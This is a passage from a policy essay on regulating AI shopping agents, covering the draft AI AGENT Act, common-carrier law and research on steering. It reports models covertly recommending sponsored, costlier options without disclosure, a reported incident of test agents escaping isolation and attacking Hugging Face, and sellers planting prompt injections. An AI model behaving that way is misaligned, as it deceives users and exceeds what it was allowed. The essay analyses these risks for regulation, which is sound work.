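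Certification bodies would publish standards and assess agents periodically. A certified provider would be presumed to have met its duties, though the FTC could rebut that presumption with evidence. A body could not qualify if one agent provider or platform owned it or supplied most of its revenue, but it could still earn all its income from the industry as a whole. It is also unclear whether certification would detect a disloyal agent.

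#### What agents would owe

Platforms' own agents would have the same duties as everyone else's. The draft lists six:

| Duty | Effect on the insurance errand |
|---|---|
| Reasonably protect the privacy and security of user data | The provider must secure the mailbox contents it handles. |
| Not benefit at the user's expense, cause foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations | The agent may not choose the $1,210 policy for the sake of the $60 commission. |
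| Use and share data only as the task requires | The provider may not use the accident history for advertising, profiling or sale. |
| Act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person | The agent should notice a gap between the old policy and the new one. |
| Keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request | The user can find out whether the agent sent the cancellation letter. |
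| Not pass its authority to another company or its AI without the user's express, specific and revocable permission | Another company's insurance agent cannot take over without the user's agreement, and would owe the same duties if it did. |

The loyalty duty is in one respect weaker than agency law's ban on secret profits. Warner's office suggests that custodial agents could earn money from affiliate links, which pay for referrals, as long as they did not put their own interests above the user's. So the provider could apparently keep $60 from the insurer with the cheapest policy. The draft also refers to benefits to the agent, which is software, but the company behind it receives the money. A court would probably read the clause to include the company, but Congress could easily make that explicit.

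The draft would also give correspondents some protection. It defines "user data" as information about any specific person that an online service has processed, so the sister's email would count. The provider could use it for the insurance errand but not for advertising.

The record-keeping duty covers the agent's actions but does not clearly cover options the agent considered and rejected, so the user might see that the agent bought a policy for $1,210 without learning that it had rejected one for $1,150.

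The rule on passing on authority could be awkward for start-ups that rent their models from other companies. If sending a task to another company's model counts as transferring authority, the start-up would need specific permission from each user, and the model provider would take on all six duties. That might be desirable, since how the provider trains the model can influence which insurer the agent chooses. The draft doesn't make clear whether this result is intended.

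No contract, terms of service or form of user consent could waive these duties. This answers the objection that providers would disclaim their duty of loyalty. The ban on waivers is also stricter than agency law, because even a fully informed user might not be able to choose a free-to-use agent that recommended only insurers that paid to be recommended, if the recommendations cost the user money.

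### Enforcement and the bill's prospects

The FTC would treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices and could remove a provider from the register. It would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. A hidden preference that cost 10,000 users $60 each would therefore count as 10,000 violations, which could make steering unprofitable even when each person lost little. The draft does not give users a right to sue.

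A provider would have to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and the FTC could hold it responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations. A single mistake might not be enough for a fine. The draft also gives the FTC authority under this law over telephone companies and other common carriers, which are normally outside its jurisdiction.

According to the U.S. Senate's record, Warner is the only sponsor of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which the Senate referred to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The ACCESS Act, by contrast, had Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

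### Objections to a guaranteed way in

An interface that admits thousands of agents gives attackers another target. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine links this risk to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack by exploiting software vulnerabilities, without any user's permission, so the incident is little evidence of whether an official interface would be safe. It is better evidence that an agent can exceed its instructions, which would be dangerous in a bank account however the agent gained access.

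Supporters reply that a separate entrance is safer than the current situation, in which agents disguise themselves and platforms try to detect them, because the platform knows which agent it is dealing with and can cut it off. Warner's office says registration would keep out programs like the personality quiz that supplied Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, with Facebook users' data. But that quiz collected its data through an interface Facebook offered to developers, so the example supports careful vetting more than registration that relies on a provider's own statements.

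The separate entrance also leaves a gap. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that, like Comet, control the user's own browser. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a provider that disliked the six duties could keep its agent in the browser and give up the guaranteed access. The most scrupulous providers would then register, and others might avoid the duties.

The draft bill also would not decide who pays for mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than they expected. The user, the hotel, the booking platform and the agent provider could each plausibly bear the loss. Existing rules on unauthorised payments only partly fit, because the user did authorise the agent. The bill would set up a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from fraud, misuse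 and genuine mistakes, but the group would consider only harm to businesses and the government, not harm to users.

Other people will deliberately cause some of the agents' mistakes. In a prompt injection, someone places text on a web page or in a message that the model mistakes for an instruction. A seller could hide a line in a product description telling agents to buy the premium version or reveal the user's address. The draft would require the agent provider to take reasonable care, but it puts no matching duty on sellers. It also leaves the FTC to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, and a description written to appeal to agents is not obviously worse than an advertisement written to appeal to people.

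Goodman thinks the technology is not ready for the duties. The bill depends on reliable records of what an agent did and why, a way to withdraw permission immediately, and better security than anyone now has. Even an honest agent may misjudge what its user wants, and an investigator could struggle to tell that mistake from self-dealing. Goodman still thinks the bill could work, because legislation can push an industry to develop standards if regulators have enough capacity.

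The timetable makes that harder. The draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, 180 days to identify or write the technical standards. But platforms would have to give competing providers documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, two months before the standards were due. Goodman notes that the European Commission has found it hard to enforce the interoperability rules in the Digital Markets Act, which is already law, against Meta and Apple.

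Goodman also doubts the regulator's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. An FTC that answers to the White House would decide which agents could enter the country's largest platforms, and could use the register to favour some companies or punish others.

Platforms have an interest in dealing directly with their customers, because shops and social networks earn money by showing people advertisements and suggesting purchases they had not planned. An agent that follows its user's instructions may ignore both. The draft ties fees to the cost and risk of providing access, so a platform could not charge for lost advertising income and might raise prices for sellers or for everyone else. Pattison and colleagues would probably not accept lost advertising as a reason to block an agent, since they regard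 relief from attention-seeking design as one of the main benefits of agents.

The objection is stronger when the agent belongs to a competitor. The draft sets no upper limit on the size of an agent provider, so Meta could use the draft's rules to send Muse into Amazon's shop. Meta would learn what millions of Amazon's customers wanted to buy. The data rules would stop Meta from using that knowledge for advertising, but Meta could still become the place where those customers started shopping.

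## The case against carrier duties

Opponents of carrier duties make four main arguments: agents do not carry anything, choosing what to show or buy is a form of speech, competition already protects users, and the common-carrier label would have harmful side effects. Some of these arguments show only that the label doesn't fit, while others also count against a law that imposes a carrier's duty without using the label. The AI AGENT Act would do this by making large platforms serve users' agents without calling anyone a common carrier.

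In *Uncommon Carriage*, Reid (2024) separates three questions that legislators and judges often treat as one: which companies are common carriers, what rules apply to them, and what the First Amendment's protection of free speech allows. Reid argues that American law has no consistent answer to any of them.

### Who is a carrier, and what follows

Under one popular test, a company is a common carrier if it offers its service to everyone. Reid points out that this makes the duty to accept all customers easy to escape. A company that starts turning customers away no longer serves everyone, so it is no longer a carrier and the duty no longer applies.

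An agent provider might escape carrier duties by announcing that its agent recommends only partner insurers. A similar problem came up in a 2017 case about net neutrality, the principle that broadband companies should not block or slow lawful websites. A judge on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, suggested that the rules would not apply to a company that clearly told customers it was selling a filtered service. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the same court, objected that this would let companies choose whether to comply and reduce the rules to a ban on false advertising.

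Market power is another popular test. Reid accepts monopoly as a strong reason to impose carrier duties, but not as a test of who already owes them. The law has often treated transport companies with many rivals as common carriers, and nobody applies the term to the few companies that dominate eyeglasses or candy.

Carrier status also restricts discrimination less than its supporters hope. Courts and the FCC decide whether a telephone company has discriminated unreasonably by asking whether two customers receive a similar service, whether the terms differ, and whether the company can justify the difference. Courts have let telephone companies treat customers in different states differently and sell customised packages. An agent provider with the same duty could still try to justify its commissions, as a telegraph company once justified its rebate to Reuter.

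### Agents change what they carry

The most literal objection comes from the Communications Act. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained the Act's definitions in its net neutrality decision, *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). "Telecommunications" means sending information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". A company owes a carrier's duties under the Act only to the extent that it provides this service. An "information service" offers the ability to generate, store, transform, process or retrieve information, among other things, and its provider is not a carrier.

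An agent handling the insurance errand does not meet the first definition, because most of its work is processing and the user who says "Sort it out" has chosen neither the recipient nor the message.

The Sixth Circuit's decision strengthens the objection because it excluded even the companies that run the wires from carrier status. The FCC classified broadband companies as carriers in 2015, reversed that decision in 2018, and restored it in 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld the first two decisions, although they contradicted each other, because courts then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in 2024, so the Sixth Circuit determined the best reading itself.

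The FCC argued that broadband companies simply move data between their customers and services such as Netflix. The judges replied that the Act defines an information service as offering the "capability" of retrieving stored information, and that a broadband connection does this even though Netflix stores the film. The FCC warned that the same reasoning would turn telephone companies into information services, since callers also obtain information. The judges thought a call was different because the telephone company transmits live speech rather than retrieving stored data.

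Agent providers are much further from the definition of a carrier than broadband companies are. According to the court, everyone agreed that websites such as Amazon, Facebook and Google offer information services, and the FCC's own list of what such companies do included machine learning.

The decision stands, and Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) reports that the groups defending the rules chose not to appeal it. One of their lawyers said it conflicts with the decisions of two other appeals courts and expected to raise the issue in a later case. The FCC's *Delete, Delete, Delete; Safeguarding and Securing the Open Internet; Restoring Internet Freedom* (2025) removed the 2024 rules from the federal code on August 8, 2025. The rules had never taken effect because the Sixth Circuit had suspended them while it considered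 the case.

But the FCC kept a rule that requires broadband companies to publish accurate information about their network management, performance and commercial terms, even though they are not carriers. Some have further duties under state law. NPR (2025) reported that net neutrality laws in California, Washington and Oregon would remain in effect despite the Sixth Circuit's decision.

The definition therefore prevents the FCC from classifying agent providers as carriers under the present Act, but Congress could still pass a new law. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft law for model providers is a separate statute that copies the Communications Act's language on discrimination and would apply whether or not a model changes content.

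The objection does affect how a legislature should word the duty of non-interference. Users often want an agent to choose the words, so the law could prohibit only changes that the user didn't authorise.

### Ohio's case against Google

In 2021 Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked state courts to declare Google's search engine a common carrier. He objected to Google's control over search results and its ability to put its own products ahead of competitors'. A trial court let the case proceed in 2022, but Google eventually won there and won again on appeal in June 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (2026) reprints much of the appeals court's opinion in *State ex rel. Yost v. Google*.

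Ohio's test requires a common carrier to transport other people's property or passengers and to offer to serve the whole public without discrimination. The court held that Google does neither.

The judges were willing to assume that Google might have a duty to pass along a user's query unaltered. But Ohio was complaining about the results page, which Google produces itself by selecting, ranking and formatting results. The court wrote, "Traditional common carriers do not create the cargo they transport."

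When considering the requirement to serve the public indifferently, the judges reasoned that courts have usually supervised carriers by reviewing their prices. Google doesn't charge for searches, so any duty of equal treatment would instead have to govern the content and order of the results.

The argument about prices is weaker for agents that people pay for, such as Dots. The argument about cargo fits some parts of the insurance errand better than others. An agent that compares five policies creates the comparison, much as Google creates a results page. When it sends a letter the user wrote, or pays an insurer the user picked, it passes on something that belongs to the user.

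At an appeals court hearing in April 2026, the presiding judge, Andrew King, wondered whether a victory for Ohio could open ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio's Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026).

Much of the opinion is about whether courts or legislatures should make such decisions. The judges agreed that Google has enormous influence. They read *Munn*, the grain-elevator case, as allowing legislatures to regulate businesses of such public importance, but not as allowing courts to impose carrier duties on a new technology by themselves. They added that the state's concerns might justify "narrowly tailored legislation designed to promote transparency or address demonstrable harms".

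In *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, Goldman reads the opinion as a warning to legislators, even though its objection to judges making policy sounds like an invitation to them. The judges also said that carrier status would trigger First Amendment review, not avoid it. Goldman, a law professor who had mocked Ohio's lawsuit from the start, is a partisan in this debate but is right about that part of the opinion. A statute would answer the objection that judges should not make policy, but not the objection that Ohio was trying to regulate speech.

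### Is buying insurance speech?

The leading authority on the First Amendment objection is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large social media platforms could remove, rank and label users' posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not properly analysed the claim that the laws were unconstitutional on their face. But the majority also explained that the First Amendment protects a company that compiles other people's speech into an expressive product of its own. It said that making a company carry someone else's views raises a First Amendment issue "if, though only if" the requirement would disrupt the company's own expression.

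How far this protection extends is disputed. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that a majority of the justices considered a platform to be clearly engaged in expression only when it removes or demotes posts that break its own content guidelines. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave online. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that leaves such decisions to an AI tool is still making an expressive choice.

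Some of what an agent does on the insurance errand has a better claim to protection as speech than the rest. A written comparison of the five policies that recommends one looks like speech, while paying an insurer and cancelling an old policy look like conduct. Those acts involve words, but so does any contract, and American legislatures have long licensed insurance brokers and regulated their commissions.

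Under *Moody*, a rule about an agent's insurance purchase would raise a First Amendment issue only if it disrupted the provider's own message, and it is hard to say what that message would be. An agent that buys a policy isn't telling the public anything about insurers. It is supposed to act on the user's preferences, so the provider can't easily claim the choice as its own opinion without admitting that the agent was serving someone other than the user.

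Opponents could answer that the recommendation and the purchase come from the same judgement. A law that dictates which policy an agent may buy also dictates, in practice, which one it may sensibly recommend. The boundary between speech and conduct would also be easy to manipulate if a provider could turn a purchase into speech by having its agent write a short review first.

A legislature could avoid most of this difficulty by regulating the payment but not the judgement. A ban on secret commissions would still let the provider prefer any insurer for any reason except the $60. A requirement to give all five insurers equal prominence would regulate the content of the agent's advice, and would be much more likely to fail in court. A neutrality rule for an agent that picks its user's morning news would be even riskier, because picking news resembles the editing that *Moody* protects.

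Calling such a rule "common carriage" would not save it. Reid describes how the Supreme Court allowed the government to make broadcasters air opposing views, but struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies. The justices relied on differences between the two media, such as the scarcity of radio frequencies. In a later Florida case, which reached the Supreme Court as *Moody*, the Eleventh Circuit appeals court said that laws using the language of common carriage face the same standards as other laws that burden speech. Of the four arguments, this one most clearly still applies if a legislature drops the label.

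### Competition between agents

Christopher Yoo, a law professor whose work Reid discusses, thinks natural monopoly may be the most coherent justification for carrier duties. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. If the market for agents is not a natural monopoly, users who dislike one agent can choose another.

A good deal of evidence supports this view. The leading model provider of 2023 had lost its lead by 2025. An agent provider can rent models from several companies or use an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run, so no model provider can keep it out of business altogether. Prices have also fallen quickly. Dots now come with a much cheaper subscription than at launch.

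An agent may become harder to replace the longer someone uses it. The user's mail and calendar stay where they are, but a new agent would have to relearn what the old one may have learned over a year, such as which emails to ignore, which airline the user refuses to fly with, and which mistakes not to repeat. The user would also have to reconnect every account and reset the spending limits. OpenAI's plan to give each Dot its own email address could make leaving harder still, because the user would have to update every insurer and shop that writes to that address. Telephone customers had the same problem until the law let them keep their numbers.

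Default placement adds to these costs, because a phone's preset assistant can start accumulating memory before the user has tried any other.

Dots and Muse are about three months old, so it is too soon to know how many users will feel stuck. Even if many do, a right to transfer an agent's memory or limits on exclusive default deals would address the problem more directly than carrier duties. A right of transfer would need some care, because the memory may contain things that other people wrote. If it included the sister's email about the accident, a second company would then hold that email.

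A more basic limitation of competition is that it punishes only the faults customers can see. The user who paid $1,210 never learned about the $1,150 policy, so she has no reason to leave. Secret commissions may even help a provider compete, because it can use the money to charge less for its agent than an honest rival does. Competition for users also doesn't protect the sister, who is not a customer, and it does little to protect an insurer whose potential customers all shop through the same agent.

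The argument is strongest against a duty to serve everyone, because a person whom one provider turns away can usually go to another, as long as the providers don't all refuse the same people. The argument is weak against rules on confidentiality and hidden payments, whether or not those rules are called carrier duties.

### Losing the FTC

Classifying agent providers as common carriers could also remove them from the jurisdiction of the FTC, the regulator best placed to supervise them. The FTC's main power is to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include a provider concealing commissions. But the FTC Act exempts common carriers subject to certain federal laws, including the Communications Act. Congress created the exemption in 1914, when railways and telegraph companies already had their own regulator.

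If Congress put agents under the carrier provisions of the Communications Act, the FCC would take over regulating them. Users would still have protections, because those provisions require just and reasonable practices and restrict the use of customer records. But the FCC's experience is with networks, which it has spent decades distinguishing from the kind of work agents do.

The exemption covers only a company's activities as a carrier, according to a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision. The case began in 2014, when the FTC sued AT&T for slowing the connections of customers who had bought "unlimited" mobile data. AT&T argued that it was exempt from the FTC Act because its telephone business made it a common carrier. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2016, but a larger panel of the same court reversed their decision two years later. On that reading, if Dots became a carrier service, the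 FTC could still act against OpenAI over its chatbot or its advertising, but it would lose authority over Dots, where the commissions would be earned.

The exemption also depends on federal law. If Ohio called an agent provider a common carrier, that would not make the provider subject to the Communications Act, so the FTC would keep its authority. Congress can also avoid the problem by giving the FTC power over carriers, as the draft AI AGENT Act does for the purposes of that act.

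Other parts of the Communications Act would also apply to AI agents classified as common carriers. The Sixth Circuit mentions duties to connect with other carriers' networks and to contribute to a fund for universal telephone service. When the FCC made broadband companies carriers in 2024, it waived most of the requirements for carriers, including price regulation. If a legislature would have to waive most carrier duties for AI agents too, it might do better to write the few it wants into a separate law, which would avoid these side effects.

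### Writing the rules without the label

Reid recommends starting with a particular problem at a particular kind of company, and gives the hypothetical example of discrimination against dog owners. A law could reasonably require broadband companies to serve them. A rule for search engines would have to allow for relevance, since someone looking for a fish tank does not want results about dogs. A forum for cat owners might need no rule at all, because dog owners can start their own.

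The same approach separates the duties proposed for agent providers. None of the rules below requires anyone to decide whether an agent is a common carrier, but they face different objections:

| Rule a legislature could write | Main objection that remains |
|---|---|
| Use a correspondent's messages only for the user's task | The four arguments offer little against it. |
| Take no secret commission that could affect a purchase | A weak speech objection, because the rule concerns payment. |
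| Show the user any cheaper suitable policy that the agent rejected | A moderate speech objection, because the provider would have to disclose something it might prefer not to. |
| Give every seller equal prominence in recommendations | A strong speech objection. Users could also get worse advice. |
| Accept every customer | Competition may make it unnecessary. |

Disclosure rules have done better in court than rules about ranking. Reid notes that in 2022 the Eleventh Circuit found most of Florida's limits on content moderation likely unconstitutional, but not some separate disclosure requirements. *Moody* later set that decision aside, so it is only weak evidence of what courts might accept. The Eleventh Circuit did think it too burdensome to make platforms explain every removal when they remove millions of posts. Showing a rejected policy should be a lighter burden, because the agent has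 already found the price and is already preparing an answer for the user.

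## Whether agents steer their users' choices

A ban on secret commissions, or a duty to show users the cheaper policy, is worth imposing only if agents would otherwise steer people without their noticing. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, though researchers have begun to measure steering in live products.

An agent could choose the $1,210 policy over the $1,150 one for several reasons. Its provider may have set it to favour insurers that pay the provider commissions. It may have an unintended tendency to pick whatever comes first in a list. Or the insurer may have worded its website to influence AI models. A ban on commissions would help only if the provider was behind the choice. An unintended tendency would call for testing and better design, and a rule against manipulation would have to bind the insurer.

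### What companies earn from recommendations

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, to adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. By August it had extended them to several other countries, including the UK and Japan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to. It promises to label ads, keep them visually separate from answers, and not let them influence the answers. Its Plus and Pro plans have no ads. Dots come only with plans at those prices, so advertising does not appear to pay for OpenAI's agent yet.

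Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that four researchers checked part of this promise by running 91 simulated accounts through more than 127,000 conversations. The 3,602 ads they collected were clearly separated from the answers. Accounts designed to resemble people from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads, but the researchers could not determine why. The separation is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that advertisers had no influence on the answers.

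Sales fees are closer to the $60 commission in the insurance example. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. It charged sellers a fee, which for shops using the e-commerce company Shopify was 4% of each sale from late January 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout*).

OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT chose among them using factors including price, quality, availability and "whether Instant Checkout is enabled", according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). A shop that had agreed to pay the fee could therefore have an advantage over one that had not. OpenAI could reasonably answer that buying inside the chat is more convenient for the user.

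That arrangement may already be over. Merchant Cost Consulting, which writes for businesses that pay such fees, says ChatGPT now sends buyers to the seller's own website to pay. Meta's planned fee on sales through Muse would create the same incentive.

Amazon has a different motive to steer users, because its Alexa for Shopping agent, launched in May 2026, can recommend products from Amazon's own shop and also buy from other retailers' websites. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives, or whether advertising relationships matter. They describe this as an example of a conflict of interest but give no evidence that Amazon has exploited it. The European Commission's decision against Google Search is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

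### Models told to favour a sponsor

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested what models do when a company's interests conflict with a customer's. The researchers told 23 models to act as a booking assistant on a flight website that had commercial deals with certain airlines, and encouraged but did not require them to favour those airlines. A customer then asked for a flight, and the model could choose between a sponsored one and a similar unsponsored one at roughly half the price. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial so that a model's bias towards a particular airline would not distort the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

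Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference.

On average, the models made the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor. Letting the models reason before they answered tended to widen this gap. When the customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one in about a fifth of trials.

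In a further test, Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1% and 20% of the ticket price and the customer's wealth between $400 and $200,000. They then estimated how much each model's choice depended on a basic tendency to recommend the sponsor, the extra cost as a share of the customer's wealth, and the money the company would earn. Most models responded to the customer's wealth. They responded less strongly and less consistently to the size of the commission, perhaps partly because many already recommended the sponsor so often that they could hardly do so more.

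If that pattern holds, a limit on the size of commissions would do little to prevent steering, because a mild hint in the instructions is enough to cause it. A rule about what providers may tell their agents would be more useful.

When a customer asked to book with a particular unsponsored airline, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time. Across all models, about 65% of the answers that mentioned such an alternative did not disclose the sponsorship, and about 21% left out the price. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so a law that prohibited only false claims about products would not have covered this steering.

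In another test, the user was in serious financial trouble. The model was instructed to promote payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted them, while every other model in that test did so at least 60% of the time. The difference suggests that developers can train models to resist a harmful instruction from the company that deploys them.

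Simply telling a model to be loyal is less reliable. When the researchers instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often under almost every version of the instructions, often at rates above 90%.

These assistants worked for a booking website, and models may behave differently when told they work for the user. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding by Wadi and Ma that models are normally less likely to choose an item labelled "sponsored", but that this effect weakens if the instructions say the agent works for a booking platform. Whom the agent represents therefore matters for engineering as well as law.

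### A repeat of the experiment

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight experiment on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on one laboratory's software or a few companies' models.

The repeat also showed how easily such measurements go wrong. Both teams used a second AI model to judge the answers. In the first attempt by Maier and colleagues, a judge reached its text limit before giving a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was only 4.7%, which made steering look rare. In another test, the judge could read the models' private reasoning, which mentioned the sponsors, and it counted this as telling the customer. The measured rate of concealment dropped to 3%, which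 made the models look open about steering.

The same researchers found a simple defence, which was to ask for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. When customers did this, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time, and the OpenAI models never did. This is good evidence for requiring agents to show users any cheaper suitable option they rejected, but weaker evidence that users can protect themselves. Someone who says "Sort it out" wants to avoid reading tables. The models in this experiment also had only two flights to list. An agent with hundreds of options would have to choose which to include, and could leave out the best.

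### Habits nobody intended

Agents can also choose badly when nobody pays them. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an imitation online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. An agent picked one for "a typical person". The researchers tested three models on eight kinds of product, including toothpaste and washing machines. For each kind, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. Because the changes were random, the researchers could separate their effect on the agent's choices from the effect of product quality.

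The table gives the estimated chance that an agent would pick a product after one change to its listing, if the chance was 10% before.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise the average rating by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Add the shop's "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

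Unlike the agents in the flight experiment, those in the first row had not been told to favour sponsors, and they counted advertising slightly against a product. The main danger therefore seems to come from the provider's instructions rather than any built-in preference for sponsors. The effect of the badge is more worrying, because a shop that awarded it to whichever seller paid most could steer even an agent designed to serve its user.

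A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the agents chose it. All three models favored the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved there from the bottom row could roughly double its price without losing sales. GPT-4.1 also strongly favored the left column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash those on the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias persisted when they received the products as a plain text list, so it was not just a result of how they read a web page.

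When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. An agent could therefore choose the more expensive of two otherwise identical insurance policies purely by mistake. Models made fewer such mistakes when the price difference was larger, and newer models generally did better than older ones.

People also favour products at the top of a page, and Allouah and colleagues did not compare the agents with human shoppers. But one popular agent may apply the same preference to millions of purchases, whereas human shoppers differ from one another. In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. The agents never chose certain brands of stapler. A seller whose brand is passed over like this could lose most of its customers because of a quirk in the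 agent, even if nobody in particular benefits.

An agent provider might not know that the order of a list was affecting its agent's choices. It could shuffle each list before the model sees it, so that no seller had a permanent advantage. Any one user's result would still depend partly on luck, unless the agent made the choice several times with the list in different orders and compared the answers.

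### Sellers who write for agents

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether sellers could increase sales by tailoring product descriptions to the buying agent. They gave a second AI model a product's listing and its competitors' sales, and asked it to rewrite the description to appeal to the agent without inventing features. They compared sales over 200 trials before the change and 200 after.

Rewriting a product's description raised its share of sales by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three-quarters of cases the change was too small to distinguish from chance, but the share of one phone cover rose by almost 24 points. A law could hardly prohibit such rewriting, since sellers have always tried to describe their products attractively. The gains might shrink if every seller did the same.

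Sellers can also use less honest methods, such as false credentials or prompt injection. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market for studying these methods, in which customers' agents look for meals and deal with restaurants' agents. Researchers can vary the restaurants' tactics and the amount of competition to test whether a trick that works on one agent also distorts a whole market, which an experiment with a single altered listing cannot show.

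Some advertising already reaches agents but may not reach their users. In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. An agent might use such a tool to search for products or compare prices. The researchers found evidence of advertising on 579 of the servers (0.57%), and 226 of them returned ads in response to test queries.

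Of the 6,499 ads returned, only 9.3% had an explicit "sponsored" label. About 42% had no label, advertiser's name, reason for the choice, mention of a commercial relationship or separation from ordinary results. Nearly two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Many of the tools returned different ads when a query suggested the user wanted to buy something, but did not change their labelling.

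Advertising on these servers is still rare, though the count is probably too low because the researchers did not test another 159,724 servers that required login details. The percentage of servers with ads also does not show how often agents encounter ads, because one popular shopping tool may get more use than thousands of obscure ones.

The finding exposes a gap in the proposed rules. Suppose the agent renewing the car insurance uses a price-comparison tool run by another company, and that company puts the insurer that pays it at the top of the results. The agent provider earns nothing and may not know about the payment, so banning agent providers from taking secret commissions would not prevent it. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest adding a standard label to every paid item in a tool's results. The agent's software could then show the label to the user whatever the model wrote in its answer.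 The tool's operator would have to label paid items honestly, but the software could check some of the labels against the links, which often contain a code identifying who earns the commission.

### Whether users notice

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers, matched to interests it inferred from the conversation. They divided 179 people among versions with no ads, unlabelled ads and disclosed ads. Even with the disclosure, 49% of participants did not notice any advertising.

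Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. When they learned about the ads, they considered them manipulative and intrusive. These results weaken the argument that competition will punish disloyal agents, because users may prefer an agent that steers them as long as they don't know about it.

User satisfaction is a poor test of honesty. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust. Its ads are labelled and separate from the answers, so this may well be good news, but a company that hid ads inside its answers might get equally good figures.

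The participants could read the chatbot's words, but an agent's user may see only a finished purchase, which gives fewer clues that something is wrong. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that ordinary users cannot check whether a company has subtly adjusted its answers to favour a product, because they have no access to the training data or methods. This is true of one person looking at one answer, but researchers who compare thousands of answers can sometimes detect a preference without seeing inside the model, as in the shopping experiment.

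### What live products could tell us

These experiments tested earlier models, not Dots or Muse, so their results may not apply to the models people use now. Allouah and colleagues found that a single update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of their trials, well below the rate they had inferred from the original study. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name.

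Laboratory tests could also exaggerate the problem. A provider that wants to keep its subscribers might never write the instructions that Wu and colleagues used, and users might catch some bad purchases on approval screens. But the tests could miss a more serious form of steering, because Wu and colleagues influenced the models only through written instructions. A provider could instead train a preference into the model, and no one would find it by reading the instructions.

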